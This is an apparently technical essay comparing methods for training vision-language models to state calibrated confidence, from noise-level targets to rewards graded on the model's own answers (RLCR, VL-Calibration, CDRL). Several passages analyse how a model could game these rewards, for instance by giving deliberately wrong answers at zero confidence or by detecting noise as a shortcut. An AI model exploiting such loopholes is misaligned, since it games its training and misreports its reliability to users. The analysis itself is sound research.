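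Suppose the target confidence at some noise level is 60%, and one model answers 90% of questions correctly at that level while another answers 40% correctly. Both models minimise their loss by outputting 60% confidence, which makes the better one underconfident by 30 points and the weaker one overconfident by 20. If the better model output its true accuracy instead, its training loss would rise from 0 to (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. The same problem can arise within a single model, which may get nearly all colour questions right at this noise level and most counting questions wrong, even though the target is 60% for both.

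CSP uses other losses, but the result is the same. Its fine-tuning stage uses cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model gives each possible number the probability P(c | x), and its preference stage compares *c* with 100% minus *c*. Whenever a loss compares the output only with *c*, the best output depends only on P(c | x). Zhao and colleagues take the answers that the model rates during training from an existing dataset. The model never answers the questions itself, so its mistakes cannot affect the labels. Because clean images are labelled 100%, training pushes confidence on them towards 100%, however hard the question is.

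### Estimating the noise level

A model could not learn this best output if noise levels were hard to estimate. Gaussian noise is easy to estimate because a picture contains so many samples of it. Suppose one could subtract the picture's content and keep only the noise, as *n* independent values ε₁ to εₙ with standard deviation σ. The average of their squares estimates the variance:

σ̂² = (ε₁² + … + εₙ²) ÷ n

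The relative error of this estimate is √(2/n). Taking the square root of the estimate halves its relative error, so the relative error of σ̂ is about 1/√(2n). A patch of 50 by 50 pixels with three colour values per pixel has n = 7,500, so the error is about 0.8%. *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for noise mixed into a single known image.

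If CSP used, for illustration, a noise strength of 0.01 per step and a maximum of 500 steps, a label of 60% would mean 200 steps of noise, with a variance of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.866. An estimate of this variance from 7,500 values has an error of 1.6%, or 0.014. One more step would add about 0.00135 to the variance, so the error corresponds to 10.5 steps. Five steps change the label by one percentage point, so a program with no information about steaks could recover the label to within about two points. The table repeats the calculation for other labels and for a larger patch of 200 by 200 pixels.

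| Label | Noise steps | Share of original signal left | Error with 7,500 values | Error with 120,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 78% | 0.2 points | 0.05 points |
| 60% | 200 | 37% | 2.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 40% | 300 | 22% | 6.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 20% | 400 | 13% | 18 points | 4.4 points |

The estimate gets worse at low labels because the noise is already close to its maximum and further steps hardly change it. In that range, the faint remains of the steak contain extra information about the number of steps, so the loss rewards a model for registering how visible the steak is. This is a point in CSP's favour, although the steak's visibility is still different from the model's chance of being right.

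In a real photograph, nobody can subtract the content exactly, and gravel or grass can look much like noise. *The Geometry of Noise* (2026) solves a simple case, in which clean pictures of *n* values can vary in only *k* independent ways. Any part of a noisy picture that no clean picture could contain must then be noise. If that part has length *r*, the estimate of σ is r/√(n − k). So a patch of 30,000 values whose content can vary in 22,500 independent ways is as useful for estimating σ as 7,500 values of pure noise.

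Real content is more complicated, and Shen (2026), in *A statistical theory for blind denoising*, worked out how much harm it can do. Shen assumed an estimator that knows exactly how likely every clean picture is. Even then, for the least favourable kinds of content, the squared error is of the order

1/n + k²/n²

where *k* now measures the complexity of the whole set of clean pictures. The first term is the error from the noise alone. The second arises because variation in the content can imitate a change in the noise. For 7,500 values, and ignoring constants, the second term is the larger one once *k* exceeds about 87. A large number of pixels therefore does not guarantee a precise estimate, and the errors in the table are best cases.

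Experiments suggest that ordinary photographs are simple enough for a network to estimate the noise level from a single picture. Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026), in *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, trained a small network to do this, with only four layers and filters of 3 by 3 pixels. Its estimates were almost perfect, and they stayed good for noise stronger than any in its training. If nothing between the layers shrinks the picture, each output depends on a patch of just 9 by 9 pixels, which is rarely enough to recognise an object.

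Networks also seem to learn to estimate the noise level without being trained to do so. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two otherwise identical networks to remove noise from photographs of 80 by 80 pixels, and gave only one of them the noise level. Both removed the noise equally well. Sun and colleagues found something similar in image generators, which turn noise into pictures step by step. Generators given no information about the noise level did about as well as those that used a separate noise estimator trained on the true levels.

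Vision-language models, however, receive an image only after a visual encoder has converted it into a list of numbers, and the encoder might discard traces of damage. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether such traces survive in 47 encoders, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from pairs of images and texts. They processed images in different ways and trained a linear classifier, a very simple model, to identify the processing from the encoder's output. With some of the encoders trained on images and texts, it identified the degree of JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing with over 80% accuracy. Chance would be 17% for compression, which had six degrees, and 33% for the other two. Many of these changes were too subtle for a person to see. The paper did not test Gaussian noise, but an encoder that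 preserves faint compression marks is unlikely to lose heavy noise.

### Why a network would learn the easier cue

Research on shortcut learning gives reasons to expect that a network that can estimate the noise will rely on that estimate, though the ability alone doesn't guarantee it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many failures of neural networks happen because the network learns a rule that works on its training data but differs from the intended one. A standard example is a network that identifies animals by the texture of their fur and fails when only the outline is visible.

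In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two properties that make a network use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input. They built artificial datasets with two features, one that indicated the right class 90% of the time and another that did so 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the stronger signal more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks did so more than shallow ones. Linear models showed little of this bias. In another test, each picture showed a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. A standard image network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less reliable.

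In these experiments, the network had to give up some accuracy to use the easier feature. Level-based training does not require this, because the easier cue, the noise level, also predicts the target better. Mucsányi and colleagues discuss the case in which two cues always agree in the training data, so the data cannot show which one the designer meant. Training on noisy pictures is a worse case, because the noise level and the strength of the evidence sometimes disagree, and the target follows the noise level. A large steak can still be recognisable under noise that would hide an olive, yet both get the same target. A model that learned to judge how well it could recognise the object would give the steak a higher number than the olive, so its training loss would be higher than that of a model that only measured the noise.

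### Better-placed noise and better-fitted targets

CSP's training pictures have noise only on the queried object, so a network can find the noisy patch and judge how damaged it is without reading the question. This undercuts a reply that CSP's supporters can make, that the model has to work out which object matters before it can judge the damage. Ghanbaralizadeh Bahnemiri, Ponomarenko and Egiazarian (2021), in *Learning-based Noise Component Map Estimation for Image Denoising*, trained a network to estimate a map of noise strength across a picture. A noise-removal program using this map produced pictures within 0.6 decibels, on a standard measure of quality, of those it produced with the true map. The noise in that study varied in strength across the whole picture, and noise confined to one object, as in CSP, is probably easier to find.

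The failure of Zhao and colleagues' variant with whole-image noise shows that the placement of the noise affects what a model learns, but not that the model uses the question to find the object. Adding the variant with a noisy plate and a clear steak would solve this problem, because the best output would then depend on the question. But that output would still be an estimate of the noise on the steak, and it would be the same for a strong model and a weak one.

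Fitting the targets to measured accuracy, as Qin and colleagues' AutoLabel does, is a better answer. If the target for each level is the model's own accuracy at that level, the best output is correct on average, and the 90% and 40% models get different targets. But individual questions still get the wrong ones. Suppose that half the questions at some noise level are easy for the model, which gets 95% of them right, and half are hard, with 45% right. The fitted target is 70% for all of them. At a fixed level the target is constant, so the average loss is

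(average of ĉ − c)² + Var(ĉ)

Any variation in confidence within a level therefore raises the loss. If the model gave 95% on the easy questions and 45% on the hard ones, its average would still be 70%, but the variance would add 0.0625 to its training loss, even though it would improve the model's Brier score by the same amount, from 0.21 to 0.1475.

A fitted curve also applies to only one model and one kind of material. Reusing the 90% model's curve for the 40% model would make the weaker model overconfident by 50 points. The curve goes out of date when the model improves, or when users ask harder questions than those used to measure accuracy.

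Another reply is that noise is a good reason to be unsure, which is true. Even a model that only checks for noise can be perfectly calibrated, as the table in the first section shows. A model that also used other cues, such as the difficulty of the question and how familiar the scene looked, could do better still, but level-based training discourages the use of those cues. Suppose a model gives 50% confidence on a sharp photograph with a question that it gets right half the time. The target for a clean image is 100%, so this accurate confidence has a loss of 0.25, and training pushes it up. The reply works only if something else in the training keeps the model using the other cues.

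### Predictions that separate the two views

The two views make different predictions about the noisy picture with an easy question and the sharp picture that a model misreads. They also differ when someone removes the evidence without leaving visible traces, such as by editing the tag out of the sheep photograph. A corruption detector would stay confident, while a model that had learned uncertainty would not. The table lists these and other predictions, and shows which the loss argument proves for a model that has reached the lowest possible loss and can estimate the noise precisely.

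| Situation | If the model detects corruption | If it estimates its chance of being right | Does the loss argument prove the first prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-type noise, but the question stays easy | Confidence falls | Stays high | Yes |
| Right and wrong answers at one level of training-type noise | Same confidence for both (AUROC 0.5) | Higher for right answers | Yes |
| Clean image of a kind used in training, hard question | Stays near 100% | Falls | Yes |
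| Model becomes more accurate, targets stay the same | Stays the same | Rises | Yes, on training-type inputs |
| Noise on an object the question is not about | Falls | Stays high | No |
| Evidence removed without visible traces | Stays high | Falls | No |
| Clean image of an unfamiliar kind, or a question that needs missing knowledge | Stays high | Falls | No |

The loss only scores outputs on the inputs used in training. It determines the best output for inputs like those, so if a network gives any other output, training stopped before reaching the minimum. That is quite possible in practice, since Zhao and colleagues made only one pass through the data in each stage. Many rules give the same training loss but different outputs on other inputs, and the one a network follows depends on its design and what it learned before.

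CSP's good results on the POPE questions are compatible with the loss argument. To add noise to an object, the program has to find it in the picture, so CSP's training pictures are meant to contain the object in question. But half the difficulty of POPE comes from absent objects, and the loss does not determine what a trained model should output when asked about one.

Findings about shortcuts suggest that a model trained on such inputs will often learn to detect corruption instead of judging its own uncertainty, but they are not conclusive. Hermann and colleagues trained their networks on artificial data and controlled how available each feature was. A vision-language model has already had a great deal of training before fine-tuning starts, and it may already have an internal signal that tracks how likely its answer is to be right. If that signal is easy to extract and falls as noise increases,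 fine-tuning could connect the model's stated confidence to it, even though a pure noise estimate would fit the targets slightly better. The model would then also be less confident on clean but difficult pictures.

Mucsányi and colleagues describe a general way to find out which cue a model uses by altering one cue and leaving the other alone. Here, that means removing the evidence without adding damage, or adding damage without removing the evidence. The first is difficult because, as Ramos and colleagues' results imply, an edited photograph can look untouched to a person and still contain traces that an encoder picks up, for example from saving the file again. If confidence fell after someone edited out the sheep's tag, the cause might be the missing tag or the editing. A fair test would also edit an irrelevant object of the same size, such as a stone in the grass, out of a second copy,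 save both copies in the same way, and check whether confidence falls further when the tag is missing.

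## The case for scoring confidence against the model's own answers

The loss argument applies to any method that fixes the confidence target before the model answers. On the third view, this argument is correct, but corrupted inputs are still useful. Damaging the inputs makes a good model fail often enough to provide examples of failure, and the resulting change in its output shows how much it relies on the damaged input. But the confidence target has to come from grading the model's own answer. In the sheep example, the model would first give an answer about what is on the ear, and the target would then depend only on whether that answer was right, however noisy the picture.

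### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed such a method for text-only models and called it reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. In RLCR, the model also states a confidence *q*, and the reward is

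R = a − (q − a)²

where *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 50% confidence, they earn 0.75 and −0.25.

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

E[R] = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the best confidence is the answer's real chance of being right. The reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

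The two models that had the same best output under a level-based target of 60% therefore have different best outputs under RLCR, 90% and 40%. RLCR also rewards a model for separating easy and hard questions at the same noise level. In the earlier example, reporting 95% and 45% instead of 70% for every question raises the average reward by 0.0625, although it raised the level-based loss by the same amount.

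The first term of the reward, which scores correctness, keeps a model from gaining by giving wrong answers on purpose. If the reward were only the squared-error penalty, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and get a perfect score of 0, while an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, would average −0.24. With the correctness term, the 60% answer averages 0.36 and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0. Damani and colleagues show that this protection depends on the choice of penalty. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, a calibrated answer with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

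Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. The model received these paragraphs among irrelevant ones, but one of the two was missing for a third of the questions, and both were missing for another third. A level-based method might have set confidence targets of 100%, 50% and 0% for the three groups. RLCR graded the answers instead, so the model could earn a high reward for a confident, correct answer even without both paragraphs if it had already learned the missing facts.

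The table shows results on HotpotQA and averages over six other datasets, which cover trivia, maths, science and common sense. The classifier in the third row is a second language model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets ECE | Other datasets AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
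| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The second row is what a model would score if it gave 100% confidence to every answer and got 37% wrong. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, but its confidence scores were less effective at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.21, and a model with the same accuracy that always gave 62% confidence would have scored 0.24. On the other datasets, its stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 21 points.

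In RLCR, the model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, which could explain some of the improvement. When Damani and colleagues added this analysis to the model trained only for right answers, its ECE on HotpotQA fell slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward therefore mattered much more than the analysis.

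*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that rewarding accuracy and calibration together creates a conflict, because changes to the model that improve one can worsen the other. This is compatible with the formula above, which describes the best possible result, not how training reaches it. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, RLCR's accuracy was only 0.9 points lower than that of ordinary training on HotpotQA and 0.2 points lower on maths.

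### VL-Calibration

A vision-language model can misread the picture, or read it correctly and then reason badly. A single confidence number does not distinguish these errors. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, therefore trained models to give two numbers. The model first describes what it sees, then reasons towards an answer, and finally rates its description and its reasoning separately from 0 to 10. After rescaling these ratings to between 0 and 1, a program combines the visual confidence *v* and the reasoning confidence *r* into their harmonic mean:

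Φ = 2vr ÷ (v + r)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. If *v* is 0.2 and *r* is 1, the harmonic mean is 0.33, while the ordinary average is 0.6. This suits the task because perfect reasoning about a misread picture usually gives a wrong answer.

The reward has three parts. The first is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second is −(Φ − a)², as in RLCR, with a weight of 2. The third, with a weight of 0.4, trains the visual confidence. The training data contain the right answers but don't record whether the model described the picture correctly, so Xiao and colleagues calculate a substitute target for the third part from the model's output probabilities.

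They take the description the model has written and run the model over it a second time, after hiding 80% of the image's patches at random. For each word, they measure how far the model's probabilities for the next word change, using the KL measure described earlier. The average of these differences is D. A large D means that the description depended on the picture, while a small one means that the model would have written much the same without seeing most of it. They also calculate the average entropy H of the model's predictions with the full picture, which is low when the model strongly favours one word at each step. The visual score is

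S = log D − log H

with a tiny constant added to D and H to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

Suppose the model is choosing between "tag" and one other word for the object on the sheep's ear, and gives "tag" a probability of 90%. If masking the picture reduces this to 10%, D is 1.76, H is 0.33 and S is about 1.7. If masking reduces it only to 80%, D is 0.037 and S is about −2.2. The model gives "tag" the same probability in both cases when it has the picture, but in the second case that probability depends little on the picture.

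Masking is a form of corruption, but the training targets don't come from the amount of masking. Every picture loses the same share of its patches, yet two pictures can produce very different targets. Each target applies to the model's description of the intact picture, and the model never has to rate the masked one.

The visual target is still only a substitute for a graded outcome. A correct word that is easy to guess, such as "grass" under a sheep, can get a low score. Xiao and colleagues checked the score on 1,500 picture descriptions, using Gemini 3 Pro to judge which were correct. The score separated correct from incorrect descriptions with an AUROC of 0.746, which is useful but far from perfect.

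Converting the score into a target adds another problem. They subtract the training batch's average score, divide by the standard deviation, and apply a function that maps 0 to 0.5, so a description of average certainty always gets a target of 0.5, however good the model's vision is. If a model followed this target exactly, its overall confidence for such a description could not exceed 0.67, even with perfect confidence in its reasoning. The larger weight on Φ works against this limit when the model is usually right.

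However, that larger weight weakens RLCR's protection against deliberate errors. Leaving the visual term aside, a calibrated answer with probability *p* of being right receives an average reward of p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1). This reward is negative when *p* is below one half, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score higher on hard questions. Accuracy rose in the experiments, so the models do not seem to have exploited this on a large scale.

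### Results and ablations

Xiao and colleagues trained models on 12,000 visual reasoning problems and tested them on 13 benchmarks, mostly about maths and diagrams. They also trained the same models with several competing methods. Of these competing methods, RLCR performed best on average.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Before training | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
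| | Best competing method | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| | VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Before training | 61.0% | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| | Best competing method | 73.1% | 0.670 | 0.171 |
| | VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.764 | 0.071 |

The paper's text gives the larger model's starting ECE as 0.204, but the results for the 13 benchmarks average 0.401. The improvement was uneven. On MMMU-Pro, the smaller model's ECE was 0.335, about the same as the best competitor's 0.340. On two benchmarks of easier questions, the smaller model was well calibrated before training.

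Xiao and colleagues first trained with RLCR alone, then added the parts of their method step by step. For the smaller model, RLCR alone achieved nearly four-fifths of the total reduction in ECE, without corrupted images.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR with one confidence number | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two numbers, no visual target | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
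| Visual target from entropy only | 68.8% | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| Visual target from masking only | 70.9% | 0.721 | 0.124 |
| Visual target from both | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Both, plus adjusted penalties | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Asking for two numbers made almost no difference by itself. Adding a visual target reduced the ECE considerably, and entropy, which needs no masked image, worked as well as masking. Combining them left the ECE at the same level but raised accuracy by 2.7 points and AUROC by 0.028 compared with entropy alone. Masked images therefore seem to help a model answer correctly and rank its answers, with no clear benefit for calibration. The combination also kept training stable, whereas the model's word choices became steadily more predictable with entropy alone and more random with masking alone.

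The adjusted penalties in the last row apply to answers that score worse than the model's other attempts at the same question. Training makes such answers less probable, and the adjustment changes the penalty on each word of the description by up to 10%, raising it for words with a low visual score and lowering it for words with a high one. Because the score combines masking with entropy, masked images may have contributed to the final improvement in ECE. The ablation doesn't test this step with entropy alone, so it doesn't show how much they contributed.

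The strength of the damage mattered even though it never served as a label. Hiding only 20% of the patches gave an ECE of 0.188 and an accuracy of 65.0%, worse than RLCR without any masked images. Hiding half gave an ECE of 0.151, and hiding the whole image gave 0.142. Strong blur and strong noise worked almost as well as the 80% mask, with ECEs of 0.105 and 0.110. A weak mask leaves most of the image visible, so the model's output may change little even when it relies on the image. Designers of outcome-based methods therefore still have to choose the damage carefully.

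Xiao and colleagues evaluated the same trained model with five random seeds, and the AUROC varied by about 0.01. This doesn't measure variation between training runs, so small differences between rows in the ablation table could still be due to chance in training.

Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from DynaMath, a set of maths problems that require a picture, and compared the models' average confidence with and without them. The untrained model's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.70, RLCR's from 0.94 to 0.53, and VL-Calibration's from 0.83 to 0.22. Training on intact images with graded answers left RLCR far too confident when the image was missing, and VL-Calibration's visual target corrected much of this. A missing image is easy to notice, though, and VL-Calibration's remaining errors were subtler. They found that its confident wrong answers were most often caused by the model describing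 something that was not in the picture.

### Confidence-Driven Reinforcement Learning

Du and colleagues' method, Confidence-Driven Reinforcement Learning (CDRL), combines an outcome-based reward with a reward for reacting to noise. In an initial experiment, they gradually added noise to the parts of an image that held the key evidence. Accuracy dropped sharply, but the models' average internal confidence hardly changed. CDRL is meant to make confidence fall in this situation. It improved calibration only slightly on undamaged images.

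Du and colleagues selected 1,936 of the 11,764 questions in six benchmarks and made a noised copy of each question's image. They placed the noise using attention maps from the encoder CLIP, which show the areas of the image that most influence CLIP's output. These maps depend on the image alone, so the noise can miss the object the question is about.

#### Which way the confidence measure runs

For each word piece in an answer, Du and colleagues take the *k* most probable candidates and calculate

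C = −(1/k) · Σ log p(i)

They then average C over the whole answer. According to the paper, a lower value means greater certainty. But one of its illustrations labels 15.2 as low confidence and 17.3 as high, and the reward is larger when right answers have higher values.

The illustration and the reward are correct, but the sentence is backwards, because higher values of C mean greater certainty. With *k* set to 5, C is 1.6 if all five candidates have a probability of 20%. If one has 99% and the other four have 0.25% each, C is 4.8, because the logarithms of the four tiny probabilities are large negative numbers. Du and colleagues took the measure from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), who also interpret it this way in *Deep Think with Confidence*. The confusion probably comes from a more common measure, the negative log-probability of the word piece the model chose, for which lower values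 do mean greater certainty. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explicitly distinguishes the two.

#### The two reward terms

If C is the confidence in an answer to the original image and C′ the confidence in an answer to the noised copy, the confidence part of the reward is

α · tanh(β(C − C′)) + (2a − 1) · C_norm

Here *a* is again 1 for a right answer to the original image and 0 for a wrong one, and C_norm is a rescaled version of C. The constants α and β set the size of the first term and how quickly it levels off. Separate rewards cover the correctness and format of the answer.

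The first term rewards a fall in confidence under noise, whether or not the answer to the noised image is right. Suppose the model is asked which animal is in a photograph of a sheep, and noise covers the sheep's head. The model can still recognise the sheep by its wool and legs, so it should stay confident, but it gets a higher reward if its confidence drops. This term has no numerical target for each noise level, but it shares the main flaw of level-based training because the presence of noise alone determines which way confidence should move.

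Training also updates the model only on its answers to the original images, so it cannot lower C′ directly. The simplest way to increase the first term is therefore to raise C, the confidence on clean images, even when the answer is wrong. For wrong answers, the second term favors lowering C. The net effect depends on the constants and on how the program rescales C.

The second term uses the model's own outcomes but does not reward calibration. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the term's average is (2p − 1) · C_norm, which is highest at maximum confidence when *p* is above one half and at minimum confidence when it is below. A model maximizing this term would therefore give the same confidence to an answer with a 60% chance of being right as to one with a 99% chance. RLCR's squared error avoids this because its penalty grows faster as confidence moves further from the outcome.

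#### Results on noised images

C is the negative logarithm of the geometric mean of the top candidates' probabilities, so the trained model's drop of 1.39 under noise means that this mean became about four times as high, as it does when the model spreads probability more evenly among them. Confidence also fell when Du and colleagues hid part of the image, changed the viewpoint or applied a mosaic, none of which was the noise used in training.

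The larger reaction to noise did not help the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On noised images alone, the AUROC was 0.600 before training and 0.602 after. The corruption-detection view predicts this result, because a model that only detects noise would lower its confidence by about as much for right answers as for wrong ones. On hidden, rotated and mosaic images, the AUROC rose by about 0.02, compared with 0.05 on the original images.

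Even the slight fall in ECE on clean images may not reflect better confidence estimates. Training also raised accuracy on the same benchmark, Math-Vision, from 23.0% to 26.4%. If the model was overconfident throughout, as an ECE above 0.6 suggests, this 3.4-point rise in accuracy would by itself reduce ECE by 3.4 points, more than the actual reduction of 2.3 points.

The ablations do not show what the noised images contributed, because Du and colleagues did not train a model with only one of the two confidence terms. They compared CDRL alone, a voting scheme used when the model answers questions, and both together. The combination reached 42.4% on Math-Vision, but the voting scheme used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a helper and reached 38.0% without CDRL.

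### Surface cues under an outcome-based reward

Scoring confidence against the model's own answers removes the penalty for using better evidence, but it does not force the model to use it. If the part of the model that produces the confidence score responds only to noise, it can at best report the model's average accuracy at each noise level. The result is a corruption detector with well-fitted targets, much like the one Qin and colleagues' AutoLabel produces.

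Adding damaged images to the training data even increases the reward for detecting noise. The model in the first section that only checks for noise lowers its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17 by reporting 90% or 50% confidence, depending on whether it detects noise, instead of always reporting 70%. Detecting noise therefore raises an RLCR-style reward by 0.04. If all the images were clean, it would add nothing. The model could increase its reward further by also judging how hard each question is, but noise is so easy to detect that training might stop before the model learns to do that. Research on shortcuts gives reason to expect this.

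Damani and colleagues' separate classifiers show how well a model can judge answers without access to the answering model's internal state, because they saw only the text of the question and the answer. With training on maths problems, a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78 on maths and RLCR reached 0.67. On other subjects, the classifier fell to 0.55 and RLCR to 0.60. A classifier trained on outcomes apparently learns to use many clues in the text of a maths solution that suggest whether it is right, such as its topic or obvious slips, but many of these clues are useless on other subjects.

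Answer length is another such cue. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested the confidence score of Fu and colleagues on a small text model that wrote 16 solutions to each of 500 maths problems. The score was the lowest average confidence over any stretch of 2,048 word pieces. Within each problem, it separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.585 on one benchmark and 0.625 on another. Preferring shorter solutions gave 0.715 and 0.636. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, neither this score nor average confidence, which Du and colleagues use, did better than chance. Rewarding high scores on right answers could therefore partly teach a model to write briefly.

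These objections are less serious than the loss argument against level-based targets, because a model with an outcome-based reward always gains by finding a cue that better predicts its errors. The case is weaker where it claims that corruption helps by provoking errors. Damani and colleagues trained a model on maths without damaged inputs, and its ECE on maths was still only 0.10, compared with 0.26 when the reward was for right answers only. VL-Calibration and CDRL never train the model on its answers to damaged images, so neither method tests the claim. A direct test would train two copies of a vision-language model with RLCR's reward, one on clean images only and one on a mixture of clean and noised images, and compare their AUROC on new clean images and separately at each noise level.

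## Transfer to naturally ambiguous inputs

A sharp, well-lit photograph can still be ambiguous. Suppose a brown animal is far off in a field with its back to the camera. It could be a deer or a horse, and a careful observer would give each about a 50% chance. The picture has no noise or blur, so a model that only detects corruption would be close to 100% confident, while one that judges the evidence for its answer would be about 50% confident. These two models cannot be told apart on most clean photographs, because high confidence is justified on nearly all of them.

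### Votes as a measure of ambiguity

One number can summarise how much people disagree about a picture. If there are K classes and *p*ᵢ is the share of people who choose class *i*, the entropy of the votes is

H = −(1/log K) · Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

The entropy is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 when the votes are spread evenly over all the classes. With ten classes, a picture that half the people call a deer and half call a horse has an entropy of 0.30.

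Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 votes of this kind for a dataset called CIFAR-10H. It covers the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Each of 2,571 online participants sorted 200 pictures, so every picture received about 51 votes. Peterson and colleagues chose such small pictures partly because people rarely disagree about high-resolution photographs of distinct classes. Some of the ambiguity in CIFAR-10H therefore comes from low resolution, which is itself a kind of damage. But all the pictures have the same resolution, so a model cannot use resolution alone to identify the ambiguous ones.

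FER+ is a set of small greyscale photographs of faces. In *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016) asked ten people to assign each face one of eight emotions. Disagreement often comes from the expression itself rather than from missing detail, since a face can look happy and surprised at once. To see how many people one needs to ask, they treated the majority of all ten as correct and compared smaller groups with it. The majority among three people matched it for only 46% of the faces, among five for about 67%, and among seven for over 80%. Even ten votes give only a rough measure of how opinion is divided. If half of all people would call a face sad, the share among ten of them has a standard error of 16 percentage points, compared with 7 among 51.

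### Certainty that follows cropping

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023), in *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*, compared a network's uncertainty with both missing information and human disagreement. Their network places each picture *x* on a sphere, where similar pictures should lie close together. Instead of a single point, it gives a probability for every location *z*:

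P(z | x) = C(κ) · exp(κ μ·z)

Here μ is the most likely location, κ is the network's certainty, and C(κ) makes the probabilities sum to one. A low κ spreads the probability over a wide region. Training draws pictures of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. It includes no target values for κ, but a high κ increases the loss when the network puts a picture in the wrong place. Kirchhof and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the κ with the lowest loss is the true one.

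They trained the network on CIFAR-10H, drawing each picture's class from its votes every time they used it. They then tested κ, the network's certainty, on new pictures using rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities put the pictures in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. When they cropped each picture to a random size between 25% and 100% of the original, certainty had a correlation of 0.68 with crop size. The correlation between uncertainty and the entropy of the votes was only 0.29. Two other training losses gave the same pattern, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.28 for one and 0.51 and 0.14 for the other.

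The network was not trained on level-based targets, so the result cannot show whether such training carries over to ambiguous images. It does show that a model's uncertainty can track missing information well but natural ambiguity poorly, so good results on damaged images cannot replace a test on ambiguous ones.

The gap between 0.68 and 0.29 probably overstates the real difference somewhat. Kirchhof and colleagues chose the best stage of training by its correlation with crop size, which favours the 0.68. Votes are also a noisier measure than crop size, and noise lowers a correlation. It roughly multiplies the correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability, which here is the correlation between the votes of two separate groups of people. Noise alone would reduce 0.68 to 0.29 only if the reliability were (0.29 ÷ 0.68)² = 0.18. With 51 votes per picture, the reliability is probably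 higher, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Blur and doctors' disagreement

A network can also learn to predict disagreement directly. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer et al., 2019; first released in 2018) compares this with training a classifier on the labels and then calculating disagreement from its class probabilities. One of the paper's measures of disagreement is the chance that two randomly drawn labels differ, 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ².

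The two-step method overestimates disagreement when the people who label the pictures have information that the network doesn't. Suppose two patients' eye photographs look the same, but their medical histories lead every doctor to give one patient grade 1 and the other grade 3. A classifier that is given only the photograph assigns each grade a probability of 50%, which implies a disagreement of 0.5, although the doctors agree about both patients. A network trained directly on the disagreement would learn to predict 0.

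In one experiment, Raghu and colleagues blurred images of house numbers and images from CIFAR-10. They then drew three artificial labels for each image, making wrong labels more likely for blurrier images. The last column of the table follows from their label probabilities.

| Strength of blur (variance) | Chance that a label is correct | Chance that the three labels differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
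| 1 | 92% | 22% |
| 2 | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 52% | 85% |

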